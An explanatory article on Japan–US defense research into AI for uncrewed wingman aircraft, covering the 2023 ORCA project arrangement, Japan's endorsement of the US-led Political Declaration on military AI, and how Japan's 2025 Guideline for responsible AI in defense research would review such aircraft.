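# Japan–US defense cooperation on AI for uncrewed and autonomous systems

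## What did Japan and the United States agree to develop?

Japan and the United States, which are treaty allies, agreed on 22 December 2023 to develop artificial intelligence (AI) software for military drones. Japan's Ministry of Defense and the US Department of Defense signed a project arrangement, the document they use to open joint research, and named the research Overwhelming Response through Collaborative Autonomy. Their announcements mention no jointly built aircraft, and the piloted fighter that the drones would accompany belongs to a separate programme, which Japan runs with the United Kingdom and Italy.

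The project is based on crewed–uncrewed teaming, which means flying uncrewed aircraft alongside a piloted one. Air forces also call the uncrewed aircraft loyal wingmen or collaborative combat aircraft. Asian Military Review's *Boeing Japan Secures ATLA Contract for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Simulations* gives the example of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a drone that Boeing is developing for the Royal Australian Air Force. Such aircraft might gather intelligence, jam an enemy's electronics or fight, depending on which roles the buyer chooses. In mid-2024, Australia was planning to leave its Ghost Bats unarmed and use them for reconnaissance.

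A pilot flying one aircraft cannot steer several more by hand, so the uncrewed ones need autonomy, the ability to operate without further human intervention once activated. This can be limited to holding formation, with orders needed for everything else, or extend to choosing a route, when to switch on the radar and what to attack. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal expects the drones that accompany the next generation of fighters to use AI to operate "with a high degree of autonomy".

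### A fighter without an American partner

Japan, the United Kingdom and Italy are developing the fighter through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) and aim to have it by 2035. It is meant to replace Japan's F-2s and the British and Italian Eurofighters. The United States is not a partner. According to the Japanese news site Nordot, Japan had first hoped to work with American defense firms but looked elsewhere because of strict US rules on the confidentiality of information. GCAP became Japan's first joint development of defense equipment with a country other than the United States.

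The United States is not part of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which will settle the design of Japan's next fighter, although Japanese and American aircraft would have to operate together in a crisis around Japan. The two countries' defense ministries addressed this on 8 December 2022 in a statement published by EDR Magazine as *U.S. Department of Defense and Japan Ministry of Defense Joint Statement* (2022). The United States declared its support for Japan's work with Britain and Italy. The ministries said they had held several rounds of talks about autonomous systems, which they thought could be useful to Japan's next fighter "among other platforms", and had agreed to start concrete cooperation within the next year. The statement does not commit either country to a sum of money or a particular technology, and "among other platforms" allows for uses unrelated to GCAP.

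In October 2023, President Joe Biden received Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at the White House, and the two leaders announced their "intention to explore trilateral cooperation with Japan on Unmanned Aerial Systems". They hoped for faster technology transfer and better interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. Aviacionline, an aviation news site, reported this as an agreement to join Japan in developing next-generation drones, but in the words it quoted, the two governments said only that they intended to explore cooperation with Japan.

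The project arrangement followed on 22 December 2023, a year and two weeks after the promise of concrete cooperation within a year. Only the Japanese and American defense ministries signed it.

### What the announcements disclose

This account of the joint research project is based on the announcements that launched it and on press reports quoting them. These sources describe what the two ministries set out to do in December 2023, but not how far the work has progressed since.

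The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Japan MoD, US DoD sign joint agreement for AI, UAS research*, presents the project as a direct result of the 2022 statement. The project's stated aim is to "revolutionize airborne combat" by combining advanced uncrewed aircraft with AI and machine learning, in which programs derive their behaviour from data or repeated trials instead of written rules. The Air Force expects the resulting AI to go into drones that fly beside Japan's next fighter, though the research may not reach an aircraft.

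On the Japanese side, the Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency (ATLA), the part of the Ministry of Defense that develops and buys equipment, announced the project in a brief statement. It said that the AI "will be used to determine the behaviour of unmanned aircraft", as Kadidal and Kumar reported in *Japan to develop AI with US for ‘Loyal Wingman' UAVs* for the defense publisher Janes. This describes software that helps decide what the aircraft does, not a program that sorts reconnaissance photographs on the ground or schedules maintenance. But "behaviour" could mean anything from keeping a safe distance behind the lead fighter to releasing a weapon, and the words that Janes and FlightGlobal quote do not specify which.

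Neither the Air Force's release nor ATLA's statement, as those outlets quote it, gives a budget, a schedule or test results, or specifies which country's engineers will do which part of the work or whose drone will carry the software. The largest gap concerns human control. The announcements do not specify whether a pilot must approve each action, can only veto actions, or sets a task and leaves the drone to carry it out. Anyone assessing this aircraft against the US-led Political Declaration on military AI or the Japanese ministry's 2025 Guideline for defense research must do so without that information.

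It is also unclear from the announcements whether Britain and Italy could see or use what the project produces. If American confidentiality rules helped push Japan towards European partners, the same rules could plausibly affect code that Japanese and American engineers write together for uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside the fighter Japan is building with Britain and Italy.

The two governments gave nearly identical reasons. ATLA said in a statement quoted by FlightGlobal that the work would "ensure the interoperability and technological superiority of the Japan-US alliance", and the U.S. Air Force wrote much the same. In 2022 the ministries had also cited joint responses to future threats in the Indo-Pacific. Each side has a further interest that follows from GCAP, the fighter project Japan shares with European partners. According to Nordot, the United States has sought closer defense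 cooperation with Tokyo even though it is not part of the project. Japan needs the fighter to work with American aircraft.

Outside observers have offered another reason, that the two countries' skills complement each other. Braden Allenby, an engineering professor at Arizona State University, told the US military newspaper Stars and Stripes that Japan is particularly strong in robotics, with a "deep ecosystem" of firms behind the leading few, while the United States leads the world in AI. A Japanese official, whom Aviacionline quoted from Nikkei Asia, claimed that Japan has relevant technology in both fields. Nothing in the announcements shows that the ministries have divided the work into Japanese robotics and American AI.

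### Japan's own work on uncrewed wingmen

Japan also funds its own research into this kind of aircraft, separately from the joint project. Kadidal and Kumar report that the defense budget for fiscal year 2022 set aside 10.1 billion yen, then about $70.9 million, to study how combat-support drones can coordinate with crewed aircraft. That fiscal year ended in March 2023, nine months before the two ministries signed the project arrangement. The figure covers Japan's national research and should not be used in place of the joint project's missing budget figure.

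On 18 October 2024, ATLA signed a contract worth 155,177,000 yen, roughly $1 million, with Boeing Japan, the American company's local subsidiary. Asian Military Review reports that under the contract, Boeing Japan runs simulation tests for a prospective drone that could fight alongside crewed aircraft. ATLA explained that no other company had the right to use the simulation software the tests required, and that Boeing Japan also had suitable staff and equipment. Although Boeing Japan's parent is American, the contract is a purchase from a supplier, not an agreement between governments. The sum is about one sixty-fifth of what Japan had set aside in 2022.

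The contract also did not settle which aircraft Japan will fly. At the end of 2024, there were several possible aircraft for the joint project's software, but none had been announced. Asian Military Review considered the Ghost Bat a possible candidate, partly because its modular nose section can take different payloads for different customers. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was working on concepts for a tactical combat drone and a support aircraft for crewed planes, both with the GCAP fighter in mind.

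### Statements by leaders and ministers since 2024

Japanese and US leaders and defense ministers have discussed uncrewed aircraft again several times since the signing, mostly with Australia. In April 2024, President Biden and Prime Minister Fumio Kishida followed up on the White House's October 2023 announcement. They said they were "exploring cooperative opportunities" in collaborative combat aircraft and autonomy, according to the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They also planned a working group on training future fighter pilots, which would cover topics including AI and advanced simulators.

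Three weeks later, on 2 May 2024, the Australian, Japanese and American defense ministers signed the first trilateral document, an arrangement for joint research, development, testing and evaluation, as Japan's Ministry of Defense recorded in *United States-Japan-Australia Trilateral Defense Ministers' Meeting (TDMM) 2024 Joint Statement* (2024). Under it, their ministries would "further discuss" composite materials for aerospace and collaborative combat aircraft with autonomous systems.

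The fullest text on the bilateral work is the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee (“2+2”)* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Defense, from the meeting of the two countries' foreign and defense ministers on 28 July 2024. The ministers listed the joint research project, under the acronym ORCA, among major arrangements they had recently signed. They supported cooperation to make the GCAP fighter interoperable with American aircraft and uncrewed systems, which is the closest Washington comes to a formal interest in the fighter. They also announced a second joint drone research project, on runtime assurance, scheduled to start in the first half of 2025.

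Runtime assurance is relevant to the question of control that the 2023 announcements leave open. Engineers cannot easily prove in advance that a controller produced by machine learning will behave safely in every situation, but they can run a simpler, better understood program beside it to monitor it in flight. If the learned controller is about to break a limit, for example by flying too close to another aircraft, the monitor overrides it or hands over to a backup. This keeps the machine within limits that people set beforehand, but it does not by itself put a person in charge of any particular decision. The ministers' statement gives no detail about which limits the research would cover.

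In November 2024 the three defense ministers met again. According to the *Australia-Japan-United States Trilateral Defence Ministers’ Meeting November 2024 Joint Statement* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024), they commended "steady progress of discussion" on collaborative combat aircraft and committed to finding opportunities to cooperate. Maritime cooperation was slightly further along. Japan was consulting the members of AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, on making its autonomous maritime systems interoperable with theirs, and had observed one of their exercises that October.

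By May 2025 the air forces had completed a Trilateral Concept on Human Machine Teaming in the Air Domain, which the ministers welcomed. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Trilateral Defense Consultations Ministerial Meeting Joint Statement* (2025) describes it as progress towards their aims for collaborative combat aircraft. A military concept is an agreed description of how forces would operate, so this went further than exploring but was well short of shared equipment. The only joint research for which the statement sets a date is on composite materials, which the three countries intended to begin by mid-2026.

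The Japan–US texts of 2026 are largely about missiles and repairs. ATLA's commissioner, Hajime Aoyagi, met his American counterpart in Washington in April, and the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *The 4th Japan-U.S. Defense Industrial Cooperation, Acquisition, and Sustainment (DICAS 2.0)* (2026) records cooperation on supply chains for small drones. (The "CCA" in that release is a circuit card assembly, a missile part, not a collaborative combat aircraft.) When Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi met Secretary Pete Hegseth in Singapore in May, they welcomed technology cooperation with Australia in general terms, according to the ministry's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2026). Their October meeting in the Philippines produced a plan to assemble air-to-air missiles in Japan, and Jiji Press's *(Update) Japan Tells U.S. of Plans to Boost Denial Defense Capabilities* (2026)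 mentions neither AI nor drones. These short summaries cover what ministers chose to publicise on the day, so they don't show what became of a research project.

Practical work on autonomous systems has continued in other settings. Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Ministerial statement on enhancing Australia-Japan defence cooperation, Canberra, Australia* (2026) records that Japan and Australia agreed in August 2026 to set up a framework for using Australian ranges to test capabilities, including autonomous ones. The United States is not a party to that agreement, but it did join both countries in an experiment during Exercise Keen Sword 27 in Japan, described in Australian Defence Magazine's *Trilateral experiment tests autonomous maritime systems* (2026). A Japanese underwater drone sent its position to an Australian communications node, which passed it through an American gateway to an American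 ground station, and a command then travelled back along the same chain to the drone. The experiment showed that the three countries' machines can exchange messages. It did not test a shared AI, and it used an underwater vehicle, so we can learn little from it about the software for the fighter's wingmen.

The ministers said the most about military AI in general in their July 2024 "2+2" statement. They stressed their joint work to promote its responsible use through the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum for defense ministries, and the Political Declaration. In January 2026, after talks with Hegseth in Washington, Koizumi received a briefing on how American forces use AI. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministerial Meeting (Summary)* (2026) mentions the briefing in one sentence and does not describe its contents.

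## What did Japan promise by endorsing the US-led declaration?

On 13 November 2023, less than six weeks before it signed the project arrangement with the United States, Japan endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page set of guidelines drafted by the US government. Japan made a political promise, with no legal force, to apply ten measures when it develops, deploys or uses military AI, to publish information about how it applies them, and to keep discussing the subject with the other endorsing states.

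### The February and November versions

The US State Department presented the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Much of it came from rules that Western armed forces already had. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO had followed with similar ones. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a survey in the American Journal of International Law, treats the declaration as an international version of those principles. It counts twelve sets of practices in the declaration and identifies one significant innovation, a clause on keeping humans in control of actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. By October 2023, no state had publicly endorsed this version.

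The revised text has ten measures and no nuclear clause. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates it to 9 November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris had already announced on 1 November that 32 states supported the declaration. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, considered the new signatories the most important change, because the United States had until then been "largely speaking alone". It also urged Washington to seek agreement on the dropped nuclear norm.

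### The ten measures

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary published on the day of Japan's statement, explains the thinking behind each measure, but its interpretation does not bind Japan. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not.

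Measures A to C cover law and senior oversight. States should ensure that their armed forces adopt the principles (A). They should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their military use of AI within international law, particularly international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) (B). Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons (C). As an example, Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, under which senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In Japan too, a drone that could select targets would presumably need such oversight, though one that only held formation might not.

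Three measures concern the people who build and operate the systems. States should take active steps to minimise unintended bias (D). The measure is limited to unintended bias because armed forces may want some bias, for instance in promotion-screening software that deliberately favours officers from one career field. Relevant personnel should exercise appropriate care (E), and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand what it can and cannot do (G). The training should also reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking it through. A fighter pilot who supervises several drones and has only seconds to decide would be especially prone to this bias.

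Under Measure F, a state's own defense personnel should be able to understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind its military AI. Steene and Jenks add that this gives no access to anyone outside that state's defense establishment. The measure does not address software that two countries write together. If American engineers trained part of the AI for Japan's drones, Japanese auditors would need the engineers' data and records, but US confidentiality rules might prevent their release.

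Under measure H, designers should build each system for explicit, well-defined uses. According to the commentary, a system with a vaguer purpose is harder to test and more likely to do something nobody intended. The announcements of the joint research project describe its purpose only as determining the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. Engineers would have to narrow that considerably to satisfy this measure.

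The last two measures cover testing and the ability to switch a system off. States should test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and if it keeps learning in service, they should check that its critical safety features have not degraded (I). They should also have safeguards against failure, such as a means of disengaging or deactivating a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways (J). These safeguards can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of self-destruct systems on space rockets, which react much faster than people watching a screen. The runtime assurance research that Japan and the United States announced in July 2024 would fit here.

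All ten measures apply widely. The declaration defines AI as machines doing work that would normally take human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Steene and Jenks count payroll and recruitment software as military AI alongside weapons. The definition also covers an application that guides or changes the behaviour of an autonomous physical system, and ATLA described the joint project in nearly the same terms. The software for Japan's drones therefore comes under the declaration whether or not the aircraft carry weapons.

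### Undertakings and gaps

The measures describe what states "should" do. A second list sets out what endorsing states "will" do, and this is the more direct answer to what Japan promised:

- implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI;
- make their commitment public and release appropriate information on how they implement the measures;
- support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful use;
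- continue discussions among themselves;
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones;
- engage other countries, including in other forums, without prejudice to talks already under way there.

The second undertaking gives outsiders their best means of checking on Japan, but it sets no deadline or format and lets each government decide what information is appropriate. "Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures, where it again largely leaves each state to set its own standard.

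Steene and Jenks stress that the declaration neither adds to nor alters a state's obligations under international law. Humanitarian law bound Japan before November 2023 and would still bind it if it withdrew its endorsement. The declaration provides for no inspections or penalties, bans no class of weapon, and does not require a person to approve each attack. The closest it comes to requiring such approval is in the opening paragraph, where states agree that military AI must be accountable, including through use within "a responsible human chain of command and control". A commander who sent out drones to find and strike a given type of target could arguably meet that description.

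### Japan's statement at the United Nations

At an event convened by US officials, Japan's ambassador to the UN, Kimihiro Ishikane, promised that Japan would contribute actively to implementing the declaration and to developing further norms from it (Ishikane, 2023, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*). In the same statement, he said he expected AI to speed up the analysis of information, reduce human error and save labour, and he named unmanned vehicles among its military applications.

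Ishikane emphasised three points. AI should be human-centred, raising human capabilities "without controlling or dominating us". States should manage risk over the whole life of a weapon system and train the people who use or oversee AI. Governments should involve others in the work, especially developers and innovators. The first point is broader than any of the declaration's ten measures. The second closely follows the measures on training, testing and safeguards, and the third has no direct counterpart in the declaration's list.

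Ishikane also went further than the declaration on transparency, which he called an important confidence-building measure. The declaration provides for a state's own auditors to see its files, but Japan wanted governments to disclose more about their AI strategies, policies and military applications. Yet when Japan and the United States announced their joint research project the following month, they did not disclose how much control a pilot would have over the drones. Secrecy about performance is normal in a weapons programme, but how decisions are meant to be divided between pilot and machine seems to be the sort of policy information that Ishikane's statement covered.

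Ishikane welcomed the commitment by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and encouraged the other nuclear powers to make the same commitment. However, the declaration he was endorsing no longer contained that clause.

Japan saw no conflict between the declaration and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), a term that still has no internationally agreed definition. A group of governmental experts conducts those talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and decides by consensus. In Ishikane's view, the declaration "complements and reinforces" the group's work. Japan had taken a similar approach in the talks in May 2023, when it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles that built on existing humanitarian law. The group did not adopt them.

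Campaigners for a treaty disagreed. An official of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, quoted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, called the February version an attempt "to radically undermine global effort" towards one. The non-binding declaration gives governments that oppose a treaty an alternative to cite, though it does not prevent anyone from negotiating one and its last undertaking explicitly leaves other talks unaffected. American conduct in the talks has since made Japan's view harder to defend. In September 2026 US and Russian representatives removed safeguards from a draft UN agreement on lethal AI weapons, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

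### Endorsements, the plenary and the halt

Support grew quickly at first. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries, including Japan, had joined the initiative on 13 November 2023, and the Pentagon's news service soon put the total at 47. The total had reached 54 by the endorsing states' first plenary meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, records 161 participants from 60 countries, so some of those present had not endorsed the text. The endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, and Japan chaired none of them.

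The number of endorsing states had reached 58 by March 2025, two months into President Donald Trump's second term. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published just before that summit in February 2026, says "the process stopped" after the change of administration. A halt to meetings does not cancel an endorsement, but the American documents only partly show whether the United States still adheres to the declaration.

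The figure of 58 comes from the most informative of those documents, the United States' submission to the UN, *Resolution 79/239 “Artificial Intelligence in the military domain and its implications”*. The new administration appears to have sent it after 11 April 2025, since the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) reproduces the replies received by that date and includes none from the United States. The submission repeats the declaration's definitions of AI and autonomy almost word for word. It calls the ten measures "foundational" and presents the declaration as the basis of a forum that the United States created for governments to discuss practical steps. It mentions no meeting of that forum in 2025.

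Two later statements do not name the declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), dated 27 October, says the country sets the global "gold standard" for responsible military AI and rejects control by international bodies. The United States' *Explanation of vote* against a UN resolution on military AI that autumn welcomes engagement with other countries "outside the UN", a description the declaration would fit. None of the three documents announces a withdrawal or states outright that the United States still adheres to the declaration. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States was also absent when UN members met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI.

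### The dispute over a voluntary text

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, commended the State Department for continuing the discussion but expected little from the 2024 plenary. In The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, he described the endorsers as "basically a voluntary grouping of a hodgepodge of nations" that would share information without making policy. The countries whose military AI was most worrying were not there. China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had not signed. Analysts cited by Wang thought China preferred multilateral discussion to limiting its own military options. Bruun and colleagues note that, in the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, some governments also worried that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the effort and weaken more inclusive talks.

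American officials defended the declaration as a way to build shared practice. Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said it created "a community for all states to exchange best practices" (quoted in Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). A State Department official told reporters before the plenary that the aim was to build practical capacity. This argument has some merit, because a defense ministry that has never audited a machine-learning system can learn from one that has, even if China does not take part.

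Montgomery's objection is strongest if the purpose is to restrain rivals. A voluntary text that China and Russia have not endorsed gives Japan no assurance about their drones. The understanding Trump and President Xi Jinping reached in November 2026, that humans should stay involved in major military AI decisions, adds little assurance. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

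The absence of China and Russia matters much less for software that Japan and the United States develop together, because both partners endorsed the same ten measures and could use them as a common minimum when they review a design. The US commitment is in doubt, however, because the case for the declaration relied on regular exchanges, which have reportedly ended. Even without another plenary, Japan can still apply the measures to its own programmes and publish how it does so.

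## How would Japan's rules apply to an AI-controlled aircraft?

Japan's Ministry of Defense would first ask whether the aircraft's AI can affect a weapon. If it cannot, the office developing the aircraft checks its own work. If it can, other officials and legal experts examine the plan before the project starts and can have the project cancelled. AI specialists then examine the technology at several points during development.

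The procedure comes from the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, which Defense Minister Gen Nakatani announced on 6 June 2025. According to the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025), the Guideline is meant to manage risk across all the ministry's research and development and to let companies know in advance what the ministry will expect of them. The Guideline is not a law, but the ministry expects its project offices to comply with it.

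### From a position at the UN to a review procedure

The ministry had promised such a guideline in July 2024 in its first AI strategy, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024). The strategy selects seven fields for AI, and in all of them AI is meant to support human judgment. One field is uncrewed equipment, where the ministry wants AI to control the vehicle, decide what it does and help it work with crewed platforms. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the strategy in English and calls human involvement "essential when applying AI".

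Japan had also made commitments abroad that its engineers did not yet know how to apply. It had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration and repeatedly stated that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement. Under the strategy, the Guideline was to turn these commitments into practice.

For the legal part, the ministry drew on the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024), which sets out Japan's views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan proposed that no state should develop or use any weapon that armed forces cannot use in accordance with international humanitarian law, such as an inherently indiscriminate one. It proposed the same for autonomous weapons with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement.

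Japan acknowledges in the paper that humanitarian law does not explicitly mention human involvement, but argues for it on practical grounds. A weapon that nobody supervises may not behave as its users intended, and it may be hard to identify the commander responsible for what it did. Japan adds that, "at least in the present moment", such weapons have not necessarily reached the stage of ensuring compliance with the law. It sees advantages in weapons that have some autonomous functions and keep people involved, because they could improve that compliance.

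For weapons that are more autonomous than a missile a pilot aims by hand but still have some human involvement, Japan's paper recommends controls on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. It does not call for a person to approve every shot.

### Sorting and review

Under the Guideline, a system is low-risk if its AI's output does not affect "functions possessing destructive capability" within the larger system it belongs to. Every other system must go through a legal and policy review before the project starts. Because only a concept exists at this stage, the reviewers, who include legal experts, question the project office about the planned functions and how the armed forces would use them.

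They apply two requirements, which follow the working paper closely. A-1 requires the project to comply with international and domestic law. A-2 rules out autonomous weapons with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement. If the project fails, the ministry cancels it. If it passes, the ministry classes the system as high-risk and the technical reviews begin.

The ministry's own AI specialists meet to conduct the technical reviews at milestones such as the start of the project, design approval, the start of testing and the start of operation. They apply seven requirements, B-1 to B-7, to check that the prototype has the functions it needs to keep meeting A-1 and A-2 once in service. Low-risk systems skip both reviews, but their project offices check them against the same seven requirements themselves at ordinary progress meetings.

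### A hypothetical aircraft in two versions

Suppose ATLA wanted a drone that carries air-to-air missiles and flies beside a crewed fighter. Both the aircraft and its developers' answers are hypothetical.

In the first version, machine-learning software only plans the flight path to a patrol area and home again, avoiding storms and other aircraft. The fighter's pilot chooses every target and launches the missiles through separate controls. ATLA could probably class this drone as low-risk even though it is armed, because the test concerns what the AI affects and not what the aircraft carries. The project office would then have to answer questions like these:

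- Can the pilot take over the route in time, and is it clear which decisions belong to the pilot?
- Does the pilot know in what conditions the planner becomes unreliable?
- Did the developers test it with data that resemble real operations, including bad weather and jamming?
- What does the aircraft do if the planner fails?

Nobody outside the project office would have to agree with the answers.

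In the second version, the AI also compares sensor readings with known types of aircraft and recommends which aircraft to attack, while the pilot still approves each launch. Because its output affects the use of the missiles, the legal and policy review comes first. Under A-1, the reviewers would ask whether the concept allows the drone to tell a military aircraft from an airliner and attack only the military aircraft (distinction). They would ask what prevents an attack likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value (proportionality), and whether the pilot can still take precautions between the choice of a target and the launch, such as calling off the attack when new information arrives (precaution). They would also check for unnecessary suffering and for conflicts with other applicable law.

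Under A-2, they would ask whether the process includes an appropriate level of human judgment and whether the drone stays within a responsible chain of command. Having a pilot approve each launch would probably satisfy them, provided the pilot has enough time and information to refuse.

The technical reviewers would then return to the questions from the first version, which are harder to answer for a machine that recommends targets. B-2 calls for measures against excessive reliance on the AI, since automation bias could lead to a wrong launch. B-3, on fairness, could mean checking whether the software misidentifies some types of aircraft more often than others. B-4 requires records good enough to verify later how the developers built the system. It also requires a named person who is accountable for the system, at the contractor if necessary.

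Some designs may be hard to classify. A route planner that flies the drone into a good firing position affects the attack without choosing a target. A drone with no missiles could recommend targets to a fighter that has them. The test covers the whole system to which the equipment belongs, which suggests that the unarmed drone should go to review, but the Guideline does not define how far that system extends. It also does not specify who decides the classification, which determines whether anyone outside the project office examines the aircraft. The ministry left the details of procedures and institutions to separate rules.

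### When the link to the pilot fails

So far the pilot has always been able to reach the drone, but jamming could prevent that. ATLA is already addressing this problem for the uncrewed aircraft that will accompany Japan's next fighter, and in August 2026 it invited proposals for the aircraft's AI. The tender document, the ministry's *ＡＩ技術の適用方法の具体化に関する研究に係る説明書* (2026), starts from the Guideline's requirement that an appropriate level of human judgment be involved in what the drone does, within a responsible chain of command. It then acknowledges that this involvement will not always be dependable, because people take an uncertain amount of time to decide and their decisions may reach the drone late or not at all.

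ATLA wants an aircraft that can assess its surroundings and act appropriately when it stops receiving instructions, and that can answer the pilot's questions about its reasons in ordinary language. Bidders must be able to develop software that autonomously assesses the situation and decides what to do in combat involving several aircraft, medium-range missiles and electronic warfare. An aircraft with such software would almost certainly need the legal and policy review.

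Whether the drone would pass A-2 depends on what counts as human involvement while the link is down. On a strict reading, a drone that has lost contact could evade, keep watching or fly home, but could not start an attack. On a looser reading, an earlier order would be enough if it limited the drone's targets, area and time. The limits Japan recommended in its working paper make the looser reading plausible. The tender does not settle the matter, because it keeps human judgment as a premise but also calls for a drone that can respond well to many situations before that judgment.

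In the tender, ATLA also asks for tests with a variety of metrics and for safety mechanisms against malfunction, in nearly the same words as technical requirements B-5 and B-6. Japan's aircraft safety rules call for proof that automatic and autonomous functions conform to standards, and ATLA accepts that conventional methods cannot provide enough proof for machine learning. The reference price is about 602 million yen, and the results, which will be used in designing the aircraft, are due by March 2029. The tender clearly shows the Guideline influencing a project, but it does not record a review or disclose how the ministry has classified the drone.

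### Comparison with the declaration

The Guideline reprints the ten measures of the Political Declaration, but the ministry matched its technical requirements to other countries' ethical principles for military AI rather than to the individual measures. The pairings below are an unofficial interpretation.

| Guideline requirement | Closest measure in the declaration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
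| A-1: lawful use | B: legal reviews | Failure ends the project |
| A-2: no lethal weapon completely without human involvement | None of the ten | Closest to the declaration's opening paragraph |
| B-1: human responsibility | E: appropriate care | Asks for control to be designed in |
| B-2: operator's understanding | G: training | Concerns design more than courses |
| B-3: fairness | D: unintended bias | Very similar |
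| B-4: verifiability and transparency | F: auditable methods and data | Adds a named accountable person |
| B-5: reliability and validity | I: testing | Adds maintenance and realistic data |
| B-6: safety | J: safeguards | Does not specify a means of deactivation |
| B-7: legal compliance in use | B: legal reviews | Checks the prototype, not only the concept |

The Guideline's largest addition to the declaration is A-2, under which a Japanese project for a lethal weapon with no human involvement should not start. The declaration rules out no class of weapon. The Guideline is less definite than the declaration in two respects. Measure C of the declaration calls for oversight by senior officials, but the Guideline specifies the reviewers' expertise and not their rank. Measure H calls for explicit, well-defined uses, and the nearest equivalent in the Guideline is the legal reviewers' examination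 of how the armed forces would use the system.

The declaration also covers more of a system's life than the Guideline does. The Guideline applies to research and development, and its last scheduled technical review comes just before operation begins. After that, the units that fly the aircraft are responsible for managing the risks. B-5 calls for developers to ensure acceptable performance over a system's whole life, but the Guideline schedules no review if, say, the air force retrains the target-recognition software two years later or starts using the drone for a different mission. The 2024 strategy includes a commitment to keep studying measures for responsible introduction and operation.

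Buying an aircraft abroad could leave even less to review. The ministry's minutes, *第５３回 防衛省政策評価に関する有識者会議* (2025), record an official responsible for the next fighter telling an expert panel in August 2025 that Japan might eventually adopt a foreign drone. The ministry's pledge not to introduce equipment whose use is illegal would cover a purchase, but the Guideline's milestones are based on Japan developing the system.

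Another gap arises because the Guideline uses the strategy's definition of AI, which covers only machine learning. The ministry justifies this limit by saying that learned software brings problems that older programs with hand-written rules did not have, such as bias from unrepresentative training data. But a drone could also select targets with hand-written rules, and the Guideline's reviews would not apply to it. Humanitarian law would still apply, as would Japan's position on LAWS, which covers weapons regardless of their technology. The declaration's definition of AI is not limited to machine learning.

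### The link to the Pentagon's toolkit

The Guideline's appendix shows project offices how they might check the technical requirements with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, a collection of assessment questions and software tools for AI projects. The appendix lists 14 tools, including a nine-question test of how much people trust a system, which ATLA could use for requirement B-2. Others compare the data an AI receives in use with its training data and give a warning when the two begin to differ. If the hypothetical drone's software encountered a type of aircraft that was not in its training data, such a warning could alert the pilot to ignore its recommendations.

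The tools vary in usefulness. Some of those for B-3 check for unfair treatment by race or gender, which has little to do with identifying aircraft. The table lists no tool for B-1 or B-7, the requirements on human responsibility and compliance with the law. Meeting those requires decisions about command and acceptable risk, which no software library can supply.

The Pentagon describes the toolkit as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own, and the Japanese ministry offers it as reference information, so sharing it does not mean that the two countries share a standard. The toolkit could still make joint work easier. If both teams documented their software using the same templates, Japanese reviewers could more easily follow any American records they were allowed to see.

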